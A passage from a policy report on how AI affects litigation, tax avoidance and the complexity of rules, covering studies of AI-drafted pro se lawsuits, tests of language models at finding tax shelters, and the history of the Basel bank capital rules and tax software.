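Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of pro se cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

The number of settlements per quarter rose from about 390 to more than 900. Settlements should have become rarer if AI drafting had mainly attracted hopeless claims. Roughly 2,000 more cases now end within 180 days each quarter than before, and the extra settlements equal about 25% of that increase. This is the best evidence that the added cases are no weaker than the old ones, although it leaves out every case that takes longer.

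Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 pro se complaints on three traits common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share and estimated that 13.9% of later complaints, excluding those on standard court forms, showed signs of AI drafting. The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the rest. Yet among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the others.

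Part of this gap may come from how the study counted. People have used AI more every year, so the high-scoring complaints are newer on average. Recent cases that have already ended were likely dismissed early, while stronger cases filed at the same time are still pending. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases could distort the results. Shah and Levy avoided the problem by following every case for the same 180 days, and they found little change.

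The difference in win rates is even weaker evidence that AI-drafted suits do worse, although Law360 reports it as one more sign that they do. The win rate was 6.4% for the high-scoring complaints and 8.4% for the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Only 47 of the high-scoring cases had reached a clear judgment, and the plaintiff won three of them.

Some of the dismissal gap is probably real, though. To survive a motion to dismiss, a federal complaint needs facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot supplies citations more easily than facts about what happened to the plaintiff. Cohen-Sasson also points out that chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have talked some of them out of suing.

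Law360 describes two plaintiffs who show how much the results vary. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, sued four universities that had rejected his son. He first approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations but couldn't find a lawyer to take the cases. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. The other plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The judge struck most of them and then dismissed the case. The opposing lawyer, James Tyminski, thinks she had a viable claim and would have recovered something with a lawyer.

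The people filing these suits are often new to court. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the high-scoring complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before, compared with 70% of the others. The share of pro se litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Cohen-Sasson takes this as a sign that the benefits have not gone mainly to those with the least money. But pro se filings grew by more than half in that time, so the number of people filing with a waiver must still have risen by nearly a third.

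A settlement is the best result most of these plaintiffs can hope for, but court data describe settlements worse than any other outcome. The data in these studies omit the amount, so $500 paid to get rid of a nuisance looks the same as $50,000 paid for a genuine injury. They also omit disputes that end before anyone sues, as when a landlord returns a deposit after receiving a well-written letter. AI may well do most of its good at that stage, where a letter costs almost nothing and no judge has to read it. Companies may also pay off weak claims at that stage, and court statistics would miss those payments too.

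### What defendants paid

Nobody has measured how much more defendants now spend, so the only evidence is what their lawyers tell reporters. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White, who defends employers at Fisher Phillips, estimates that these cases cost 10 to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. Minh Vu, who defends companies against disability claims, got replies to her filings within an hour. She thinks that plaintiffs' lawyers used to limit what they contested because each dispute cost them money, and that plaintiffs with AI don't have that reason to hold back.

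If White is right, the extra cost per case matters less than the number of cases. If an ordinary employment claim costs $50,000 to defend, one filed with AI would cost $55,000 to $57,500. The extra $5,000 to $7,500 is a small part of an employer's loss from a suit that nobody would have filed before. Fisher Phillips counted 49% more pro se employment suits in 2025 than in 2024. The employer would also pay up to $7,500 more to settle a worthless claim.

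Defendants seldom recover all of their legal fees, even from a plaintiff who has behaved badly. One man has used AI to sue over his claimed right to web addresses such as "a.com", and told his opponents that he was training five other people to bring suits. The defendants' lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for looking up fake citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The judge awarded them a little over $66,000. The man appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it motions he had already filed in the lower court.

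AI may also lead people to reopen settled cases. In March 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim against her employer.

### Lawyers and debt collectors

Most of the research concerns people without lawyers, but represented parties also use AI. In the Stanford study, about a third of the complaints that lawyers filed in Santa Clara in 2026 showed signs of AI use. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts penalised people for errors that AI had introduced. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases in which lawyers had allegedly filed material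 that AI had made up. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 64 of them and defendants in 35. These counts include only people who were caught, so they may be a poor guide to who uses AI most.

Much less is known about companies that file lawsuits in bulk. They mostly use state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation. Civil filings in those courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and contract disputes accounted for the increase, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that AI might be causing the increase but that court administrators don't know.

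AI is unlikely to explain most of that rise, given when it happened. Only 1% of the federal complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from 2023 contained AI text. Debt collectors had also been filing lawsuits cheaply and in large numbers for many years without AI.

Georgetown Law cites studies suggesting that corporate filers in state courts, especially debt collectors, are using AI. It argues that unchecked bulk filing would do more harm than anything pro se litigants do. The harm would come through default judgments, since defendants in California respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases, according to *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A collector who wins nearly every case by default doesn't need better briefs, but can make money by filing more cases. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes how some courts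 have started using AI to check collectors' paperwork.

### Which contest this resembles

The federal data best fit the entry version of the contest model. When the cost of starting a case fell, people who had previously stayed out began filing in areas where writing a complaint had been the main obstacle. Hardly anyone new filed in areas such as patents, where the obstacle was expertise. Existing litigants have also put more effort into each case, but that increase has been smaller.

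The basic contest model predicts busier cases with unchanged results when both sides get the same labor-saving tool and their efforts cancel out. Results would also stay the same if the additional filings had never mattered much to judges. Cohen-Sasson's finding that complaints with more citations did no better points towards the second explanation. In that case, decisiveness is low for this kind of effort, and plaintiffs could do less of it without hurting their chances. A plaintiff who cut back alone would have a worse chance of winning if the efforts cancel out.

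The model in which one side has lower costs fits less well, because it predicts that this side will win more often. A plaintiff with a chatbot can produce a motion for almost nothing, while the defendant pays a lawyer by the hour to answer it, yet these plaintiffs win no more judgments than before. This is probably because the contest model leaves out the merits of the claim. A claim that the law doesn't recognise will fail however many pages the plaintiff files. Lower costs may still give plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks, which would be consistent with the small rise in settlements.

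There is no good evidence yet on whether AI has led more defendants in debt cases to answer the lawsuits against them. The California response rate comes from research published in 2023, before these tools had spread.

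## AI and tax avoidance

People who design tax strategies look for rules that make sense separately but together produce a saving lawmakers did not intend. By 2024, language models could sometimes build such a strategy if researchers gave them the right rules. Governments could use this ability to close gaps in the law before anyone exploits them, but advisers have more money to spend on the search and benefit from keeping their findings secret. If AI agents bring these strategies to ordinary households, taxes may become fairer but raise less revenue.

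### How a strategy is built

When someone sells an asset, the taxable gain or loss is the sale price minus the "basis", which is usually what the owner paid. The distressed asset trust, which the IRS put on its list of abusive transactions in 2008, used this rule to give American taxpayers a deduction for a foreign investor's loss. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) explains how it worked. Suppose a foreign investor paid $100 million for an asset that is now worth $20 million. The investor owes no American tax, so has no use for a deduction from the $80 million loss.

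1. The investor puts the asset into a trust, which takes over the $100 million basis.
2. An American with a large taxable income pays $20 million to become the trust's beneficiary.
3. The asset moves to a second trust, whose property the American has the right to take. Tax law therefore treats the American as its owner.
4. The second trust sells the asset for $20 million, and the American reports a loss of $80 million.

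The American paid $20 million and got $20 million back. If the loss offsets income taxed at 37%, it saves $29.6 million in tax, before fees.

The rule that carries over an asset's basis stops people from wiping out a taxable gain by moving the asset into a trust. The rule that taxes whoever can take the trust's property stops people from hiding income in trusts they control. The scheme works because both rules also apply to a foreign owner with a loss.

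Even a ruling against taxpayers can become useful to them. In 1974 the IRS ruled that when a company swapped its own shares for another company's, its basis in the shares it received was zero. A zero basis normally means more tax when the shares are sold. But a different rule taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries acquired American property, and it measured the taxable amount by the property's basis. The accounting firm PwC combined the two so that clients could bring cash home from abroad and report a taxable amount of zero. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

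Courts allow some combinations of tax breaks. A federal appeals court let business owners combine a tax-free retirement account with a tax break for exporters because Congress had enacted both. Only a change in the law can stop a strategy like that.

The American tax code has 1.7 million words and the regulations under it have 11.4 million, and courts have decided more than 50,000 federal tax cases. If these sources contain 100,000 separate legal authorities, there are almost 5 billion possible pairs. No lawyer can check every pair, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed software that would check them all.

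### What language models could do

The technology was not ready in 2023, when Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme showed that GPT-4 had got a tax example wrong in OpenAI's livestreamed demonstration. Their 2025 paper, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested newer models on 36 strategies that taxpayers had used, most of them from the IRS's public list. The list leaves out the details that would let others copy a scheme, so experts had to spend at least nine hours reconstructing each one. At the $1,000 an hour that many tax lawyers charge, reconstructing all 36 would cost at least $324,000.

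The first of three tasks was to judge whether a strategy worked. The researchers asked whether each strategy was "viable", meaning it had enough legal basis that a taxpayer who disclosed it might avoid penalties, or "correct", a much stricter standard. They then changed one step so that the strategy would certainly fail, and asked again.

| Model | Real strategies judged viable (of 36) | Real strategies judged correct (of 36) | Broken strategies judged viable (of 36) |
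|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 26 | 31 |

The last column matters most, because an expert would have called none of the broken strategies viable, while the models tended to agree that a plan could work. The "correct" column doesn't measure accuracy, since many real strategies would lose in court. The first three models called none of the broken strategies correct, but that isn't evidence of skill, because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until that happened.

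The second task was to fill in a missing step. The best models got full marks on slightly more than half of 144 steps.

The third task was to design a whole strategy from the taxpayer's situation, the goal and the relevant legal texts. The researchers gave it to two models from 2024, and a tax expert graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks for 11 of its 36 strategies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7. An answer could get full marks without matching the known strategy, as long as it was legally sound and made commercial sense.

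One of o1-preview's 11 strategies appears to be new. The researchers found nothing like it in court decisions or IRS documents. A fund shared by several investors holds two bets, one of which loses what the other gains. The fund takes the loss while the taxpayer owns most of it, and takes the gain after the other investors have increased their shares. The taxpayer can then deduct most of the loss but owes tax on little of the gain.

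The strategy's full marks meant that it worked under the legal texts in the prompt. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) concludes that the strategy would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. The researchers think it poses little danger to revenue but call it a "wake-up call".

The test left out the hardest part of the search, which is picking the few relevant legal texts out of 100,000. Every prompt already contained the texts behind a strategy that people had found. The models also couldn't reliably check each other's work. When newer models graded the strategies, their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48), and Claude Sonnet 4 gave higher grades than the expert half the time.

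So a person still had to check the results. If a tax lawyer needs three hours at $1,000 an hour to check one strategy, finding one that works would cost about $10,000 in checking at o1-preview's success rate. That is well worth paying for someone who could save $29.6 million, but not for a household that could save $500. Models have become much better at difficult reasoning since these tests, so current ones would probably do better at all three tasks.

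### Searching by simulation

Another way to find loopholes is to turn the law into a computer program and use it to test tax plans. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

In their model, a German subsidiary earns $300 million using a patent that belongs to another company in the group. It pays 90% of this, $270 million, as a royalty to a Dutch company. The Dutch company pays 90% of that, $243 million, to an Irish company managed from Bermuda. Irish law treated that company as based in Bermuda, a tax haven. If Germany taxes profits at 30% and the Netherlands at 25%, the group pays $15.75 million in tax instead of the $90 million it would owe if all the profit stayed in Germany.

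The Irish rule also helped the tax collector at first. It comes from British cases such as a 1906 decision that required De Beers, a company registered in South Africa, to pay British tax because its directors ran it from London.

Fratrič and colleagues wrote the relevant company and tax rules as code. Their program then tried thousands of ways to set up subsidiaries, license the patent and move its ownership. The researchers compared only plans that earned the same revenue in every country, so after-tax profits should have been about equal. Instead, the plans fell into groups with sharp jumps in profit between them. On average, plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax places about 2.9 times, while no other group averaged more than 0.6. A second program looked for what the most profitable plans had in common and recovered the outline of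 the scheme.

The researchers knew the scheme in advance and chose which laws to include, so this search, too, was limited to preselected material. The main bottleneck was translating law into code, which even the larger language models they tried did not do reliably enough. That has probably become easier, since models now write code far better than in early 2025. But many laws have more than one plausible reading. The system can store several readings of a rule, though somebody still has to judge which a court would accept.

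### Who searches first

In *Shelter Check*, Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that if governments get good search software first, they can check a bill, regulation or draft court opinion for unintended combinations of tax rules and fix the wording before anyone uses them. If a large accounting or law firm gets the software first, they write, its richest clients could pay much less tax, and nobody else would know why revenue had fallen.

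Governments have the easier search when they write new law. Comparing one new provision with 100,000 existing authorities means checking 100,000 pairs, while comparing all the existing authorities with each other means checking almost 5 billion. If an AI model can check a pair for one cent, the first search costs $1,000 and the second $50 million. But drafters lose this advantage when they publish the text, because any adviser can then run the same $1,000 search.

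Advisers are better placed than the government to search existing law for gaps. The two IRS units that use AI most spent a little over $58 million on it in fiscal 2024, so a single $50 million search would have taken most of that money. Two clients of the size in the trust example would together save more than $50 million. An adviser also needs only one gap that works, whereas the government has to find and close nearly all of them.

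Secrecy also helps advisers, because the IRS usually learns of a strategy only after people have filed returns that use it, which may be years later. It can then revoke one of its own rulings or require taxpayers to report the strategy. If the problem is in the tax code itself, Congress may have to act, and people can keep using the strategy in the meantime.

The government's main advantage is data. The IRS receives about 261 million tax returns a year and 4.6 billion reports from banks, employers and others, so a strategy should eventually show up as a pattern if many people use it, but may never do so if only a few clients do. Confidentiality laws keep most outside researchers from seeing this data, although anyone can search the text of tax law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given the IRS all 36 of their reconstructed strategies but published only five, to avoid helping advisers.

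Disclosure rules make it harder to keep tax strategies secret. American taxpayers must report a transaction if the adviser asked them to keep it confidential or promised to refund part of the fee if the IRS successfully challenged it. Penalties are a weaker deterrent, because a taxpayer who discloses a viable strategy and then loses may owe little more than the original tax. Tax professionals also must not base written advice on the chance that the IRS won't audit a return, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*.

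In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed that taxpayers should also have to report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the general public, a limit meant to exempt ordinary software such as Excel. But the apparently new strategy came from o1-preview, which was publicly available, so it would have been exempt too. Without the exemption, the rule might apply to almost all tax advice, since so many professionals now use AI. A rule based on features of the strategy, such as a loss that costs the taxpayer nothing, would be more practical than one based on the tool.

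### What the IRS is doing

The IRS has used AI mostly to run its own operations and to look for errors and fraud in returns. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 126 active uses in June 2025, compared with 10 the IRS reported in August 2022. Part of this growth came from better record-keeping, because 43 uses missing from the 2022 list had already begun by then. About 60% of the 126 were still in development. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed some of them for risk, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

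Finding suspicious returns is only useful if someone can follow them up. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders* describes how an IRS model analysed more than 282,000 large partnership returns for 2021 and flagged 1,617, from which the agency selected 150 for a closer look. In a separate effort, the IRS wrote to partnerships about problems in their returns. Some never answered, and others gave explanations that the agency rejected. The IRS dropped all the cases because it lacked the time and staff to act before the legal deadline.

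It's also unclear how well the IRS's AI models select cases to audit. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, a 2025 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, recommended that the IRS start measuring whether the models deliver the expected benefits.

The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. It has since hired more than 4,000 people, but its headcount has hardly changed, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general considers the headcount normal by historical standards but warns that many experienced employees have left. Audit staff fell by nearly a third, according to Money (2026), and the research unit told GAO it had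 lost 63 people who worked on AI. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

AI might make up for some of these losses. However, experience matters most when a strategy is unfamiliar, because someone has to work out why the rules produce the result and whether a court would accept it. An agency that relies on AI to choose cases while losing its experienced auditors may find more strategies than it can challenge.

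In June 2026 the IRS office that disciplines tax professionals published its first guidance on AI. *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, in Journal of Accountancy, explains that practitioners must check the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, understand the tools they use, and keep clients' data out of unsecured systems. They should also pass savings from AI on to clients and not bill for hours they didn't work. Eva Simpson of the American Institute of CPAs objected to the advice on fees, because AI tools and training also cost money and many firms now charge for the value of their advice. In November the office's director said that AI is not an "individual" under the practice rules, so practitioners can't rely on its work as they would on another professional's, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國稅局釐清* (何, 2026).

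The guidance deals mainly with AI errors. A practitioner who checks everything, protects the client's data and charges a fair fee can still use AI to find a lawful strategy that costs the treasury millions. If firms pass on their savings, more clients will be able to afford such advice.

### What happens when everyone can do it

The revenue lost to tax strategies today is difficult to estimate. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* puts the annual cost in the United States at more than $600 billion, but cites the IRS's projection of the "tax gap", the tax that people owe and don't pay. The gap includes tax on income people hide and excludes tax they lawfully avoid.

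To see the effect of spreading a tax strategy, suppose a country has 100 million ordinary households that each owe $10,000 in tax and 100,000 rich households that each owe $1 million. Every rich household uses advisers to cut its bill by 10%. An AI agent then offers ordinary households a strategy that cuts theirs by 5%, for a $20 fee. The government raises everyone's tax by the same percentage to replace the lost revenue.

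| | Only the rich avoid tax | A quarter of ordinary households join in | All of them join in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost to strategies, before the tax rise | $10 billion | $22.5 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax rise needed | None | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Cost to an ordinary household that uses the agent, with its fee | – | $9,630 | $9,977 |
| Cost to an ordinary household that doesn't | $10,000 | $10,116 | – |
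| Tax paid by a rich household | $900,000 | $910,400 | $943,300 |

When every household uses the strategy, the rich pay $4.3 billion more than they did at the start. Ordinary households gain only $2.3 billion, or $23 each, because they pay the other $2 billion in agents' fees. If the fee were $50, they would be worse off than before the agent existed. Yet none of them would want to stop, because a household that gave up the strategy alone would pay $10,481. Tax planning therefore becomes something like a contest when a government needs a fixed amount of revenue.

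The outcome is less fair while only some people use the agent. When a quarter of ordinary households use it, the rest pay $116 more each, and they may well be the people least comfortable with technology or most afraid of the IRS.

If the government doesn't raise taxes, it has to borrow, cut spending or close the gap. *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* (Cohn, 2026) reports that American taxpayers paid $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025. The additional loss when everyone joins in, $50 billion, would be just under 1% of that total and about fourteen times the fall in audit collections that year.

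A strategy this popular probably wouldn't last, because the IRS would see it in millions of returns and Congress would have a strong reason to act. Spreading a strategy may therefore be the quickest way to end it, including for the rich people who used it first. The strategies that survive would tend to be ones that few people can use. The distressed asset trust, for example, needs a foreign owner with a large loss and someone with $20 million in cash, and an agent can't give an ordinary household either one. Cheap planning is more likely to reach small business owners, landlords and investors, who have more choice than employees about how and when they receive income.

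Some of the revenue loss would be intended, as when an agent finds a tax credit for a family that had missed it.

Households that rely on an agent alone also take a risk that rich clients can pay to avoid. In the 2025 tests, even the reasoning models judged between a third and more than half of the broken strategies viable. A wealthy client has a lawyer who can catch such mistakes and who has professional duties under IRS rules. Someone who prepares a return with only a chatbot's help has neither protection, and owes the tax and possibly a penalty if the strategy fails.

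## Whether cheaper compliance makes rules more complex

When people exploit a gap in a rule, lawmakers usually close it by adding an exception, a definition or a further test. The addition creates new boundaries, and anyone with enough at stake will look for a way around those too. AI agents could speed up this cycle by making the search cheaper, as they may for tax schemes. They could also weaken a restraint on rule-makers, because people complain less about a complicated rule if software follows it for them. It's uncertain how much either effect matters, and some of the added complexity would be justified.

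### From 30 pages to 616

Bank regulators have been through the cycle several times since the 1980s. Banks lend mostly borrowed money. The rest is their capital, which belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted for risk. A $100 loan with a weight of 100% required $8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% required $4. This agreement, now called Basel I, had five weights and was 30 pages long.

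Every loan in a category had the same risk weight, so a bank could replace safe borrowers with risky ones and charge more interest without holding more capital. *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (2013), by Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability, gives other examples. Banks bought large amounts of rich countries' government bonds, which had a weight of zero. They also offered companies 364-day credit lines, because a promise to lend for up to a year required no capital.

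Regulators responded with finer distinctions. In 1996 they created a separate category for assets that banks trade, and let banks calculate the risk of those assets with their own models. Traded assets generally needed less capital, so banks had a reason to design products that would count as traded, as the Basel Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013) acknowledges. Basel II let banks use their own models for ordinary loans too, and Basel III followed the 2008 financial crisis. Haldane's *Self-Regulation's Last Stand* (2013) compares the three agreements.

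| | Year | Pages | Risk weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 1988 | 30 | 5 |
| Basel II | 2004 | 347 | More than 200,000 |
| Basel III | 2010 | 616 | More than 200,000 |

The 616 pages include Basel II, so the changes after the crisis added about 270. National versions of the rules grew more than the international text. The United States put Basel I into law in 18 pages and Britain in 13, but by Basel III each country's version ran to more than 1,000.

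All this detail was supposed to tie capital more closely to risk. Yet the average risk weight at 17 large banks fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% in 2011, according to Haldane. At the 8% requirement, that cut the capital behind each $100 of assets from about $5.60 to $3.20. Banks' assets had hardly become that much safer in the years around a financial crisis, so banks had probably found ways to lower the weights without lowering the risk. When supervisors asked banks to run identical imaginary portfolios through their models, one bank's capital requirement came out more than 1,000 times as high as another's. But the figures start eleven years before Basel II, so it can't explain the whole decline, and banks may have been gaming the simple rules as well.

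The cycle continued in March 2026, when American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan for the latest Basel rules and proposed new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). *Banks have 'commitment' issues with the new Basel proposal* (Williams, 2026) reports that by June, one possible deletion from a long-standing definition had left banks unsure how to classify large parts of their lending. Removing words from a rule can therefore create new boundaries between categories too. Each major revision of the Basel rules has taken years, but an AI agent might test thousands of ways to reclassify a bank's loans in an afternoon.

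### A simple ratio against a complex one

The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) summarises a speech in which Haldane and a colleague, Vasileios Madouros, argued for simple rules. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by following a rule of thumb about where to look as it runs. In the full text, which the Bank for International Settlements publishes, they argue that complex rules work badly where crises are rare. A large bank's models might contain several million estimated numbers but draw on at most 20 to 30 years of data. Such models fit chance patterns in past data and predict the future poorly.

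Haldane and Madouros tested this on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets in 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them collapsed or needed government help. These banks' Basel ratios had not differed significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios, which divide capital by total assets without risk weights, had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant gap.

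Haldane later said that simple leverage measures had predicted bank failure ten times better than complex ones (*Turning the red tape tide*, 2013). This overstates the case. The tenfold figure comes from a comparison that used the market value of banks' shares, which also reflects what investors knew about the banks. The Basel ratio in that comparison had no significant predictive power, and Haldane conceded elsewhere that no measure of capital predicted failure well.

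Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result was the opposite, and only the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor. One explanation Haldane and Madouros offer is that American banks already faced a leverage limit and may have taken bigger risks within it. Under a 3% limit, for example, $100 of government bonds and $100 of loans to struggling companies each require $3 of capital, but the loans pay more interest. If this explanation is right, the leverage ratio may have worked well for the large international banks partly because the Basel rules did not yet limit it, so many of them had little reason to manipulate it.

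This is also part of the regulators' case for detail. The Basel Committee wants to keep risk weights at the centre of the rules because the weights don't discourage banks from holding safe assets and can more easily cover off-balance-sheet commitments. Some of the rules' length comes from attempts to stop banks from interpreting the same term differently. The Committee accepts that the rules may have become too complex and supports using a leverage ratio alongside the risk weights. The combination should be harder to game than either rule alone, because a bank can't satisfy both limits just by moving into riskier assets or into assets with low weights.

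### When following a rule costs less

People complain when rules are expensive to follow, which gives elected rule-makers a reason to add fewer of them. The model of this restraint below was made for this report, and its numbers are invented. If each rule costs people c to follow, rule-makers add R = 100 − c rules, so the total cost is c(100 − c). The last column includes a hidden cost of 20 per rule that no tool reduces and nobody complains about.

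| Cost of following one rule (c) | Number of rules (R) | Total cost | Total with hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 2,700 |

As following a rule gets cheaper, the total cost first rises, because rule-makers add rules faster than the cost of each one falls. The total peaks at 2,500 and then returns to 900, by which time people are following nine times as many rules. If rules also have hidden costs, such as the money people lose when they misunderstand a rule or the time an official needs to apply it, the total falls only partway and ends more than twice as high as it began.

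The model assumes that rule-makers respond linearly to the cost of compliance. If they ignored that cost, cheaper compliance would simply save everyone money. The model also leaves out any benefits of the extra rules.

### Tax software and the tax code

Tax software offers a partial test of this idea, because it made complicated calculations almost effortless. Computers prepared 13% of American individual tax returns in 1987, 67% for 1997 and 89% for 2006. In *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010), Zelenak argues that Congress responded by passing rules that would have been intolerable with pencil and paper.

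One example is the phase-out, which shrinks a tax break as income rises. If a couple in the 25% bracket are in the phase-out range for the child tax credit, they lose $50 of the credit for each extra $1,000 they earn, so their real tax rate on that money is 30%. Phase-outs were rare until the 1980s. In 1997 alone, Congress attached them to a new child credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account. Phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138 million returns for 2006.

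The other example is the alternative minimum tax (AMT), which makes people calculate their tax twice under different rules and pay the higher amount. Congress designed it for rich people who used too many tax breaks, and in 1970 an early version applied to 20,000 taxpayers. Congress cut ordinary income tax in 2001 and 2003 without a matching cut in the AMT, and the number of taxpayers the AMT applied to rose from 1.3 million in 2001 to 4.1 million in 2007.

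There is also a little direct testimony from a congressional tax staffer. A writer at the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, once asked the staffer why people would put up with an especially complicated measure. The staffer smiled and replied "Turbo Tax," referring to the tax-preparation software.

Zelenak thinks it would probably be impossible to prove that software caused any of this. Complexity also leads people to use software. The Tax Policy Center's *Changes in Tax Preparation Methods* attributes the adoption of software mainly to cheaper computers, but partly to the growing complexity of the tax code.

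Page counts don't settle the question either. According to Haldane, federal tax rules grew from 8,200 pages in 1945 to 19,500 in 1974, 46,900 in 2000 and 74,000 in 2013. The growth rate rose only modestly, from about 3.0% a year before tax software existed to 3.4% while it was spreading and 3.6% afterwards. But *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, a study of the United States Code, points out that page counts are a crude measure. For example, a phase-out takes a few lines to write and can affect millions of people.

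Software doesn't make complexity permanent. Congress sharply narrowed the alternative minimum tax in 2017, when almost all returns were prepared on a computer. But its 2025 tax law added new deductions for tips, overtime and interest on car loans, each with its own phase-out.

The best evidence for the general mechanism comes from road tolls. The Tax Policy Center cites the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that tolls were up to 40% higher where drivers paid electronically, because they no longer noticed the amount. The Cato Institute's *Cracking the Tax Code* makes a similar comparison with employers withholding income tax from wages, which it says made higher tax rates easier to accept.

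Easier calculation can also make rules better. Until 1983 the IRS let people calculate interest on some loans with an inaccurate shortcut called the Rule of 78s. It withdrew the shortcut a year after Hewlett-Packard launched the first mass-market financial calculator. Zelenak doubts the timing was a coincidence, but could find no convincing example of tax software making a better law possible.

Zelenak's main objection to complicated rules is that they turn the tax system into a black box. Someone might buy a hybrid car for the tax credit and learn only when filing that the alternative minimum tax has cancelled it. An AI agent could improve on tax software by warning its user before the purchase. But agents may also weaken a restraint on complex rules that software left in place. Software does the sums but helps only modestly with record-keeping and data entry, so a rule that required a receipt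 for every journey would still annoy voters. An agent that reads its user's email and bank statements could also collect the receipts.

### When complexity is worth its cost

More rules are not necessarily worse. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, weighs the benefit of distinguishing harmful from harmless behaviour against the cost of learning and applying the distinction. The model also accounts for people who decide that a complex rule isn't worth learning.

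For example, 100 firms would each gain $10 from using a chemical that is harmless at 60 of them and does $30 of harm at each of the other 40. If the law allows the chemical everywhere, the harm exceeds the gains by $200, and if the law bans it, nobody gains anything. A detailed rule that permits only harmless uses could produce a gain of $600, but each firm would have to find out whether it qualifies. If checking costs $8, no firm will do it for a 60% chance of gaining $10, and the rule works like a ban as long as the penalties are heavy enough to deter guessing. If an agent can check for $1, every firm does so, and the total gain after checking costs is $500.

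Cheaper compliance can therefore make a complex rule worthwhile when it wasn't before. But if an inspector has to spend $9 checking each of the 60 firms that go ahead, the $540 total wipes out the gain. Rule-makers who respond only to complaints from firms would miss this cost.

Haldane argues that closing old loopholes with more detailed rules tends to open new ones, but an encyclopedia chapter on FindLaw that builds on Kaplow's model suggests that a more complex rule may lower total costs if it discourages people from devising schemes. Either can happen, depending on whether the new provision leaves fewer profitable ways around it than the old one did. Cauble (2019) makes the related point that simplification often requires more law. Reducing the number of tax brackets, as politicians like to promise, saves people hardly any work because finding one's bracket is easy. A clear definition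 of who counts as an employee might save far more work, though it would make the code longer.

### The lobby for complexity

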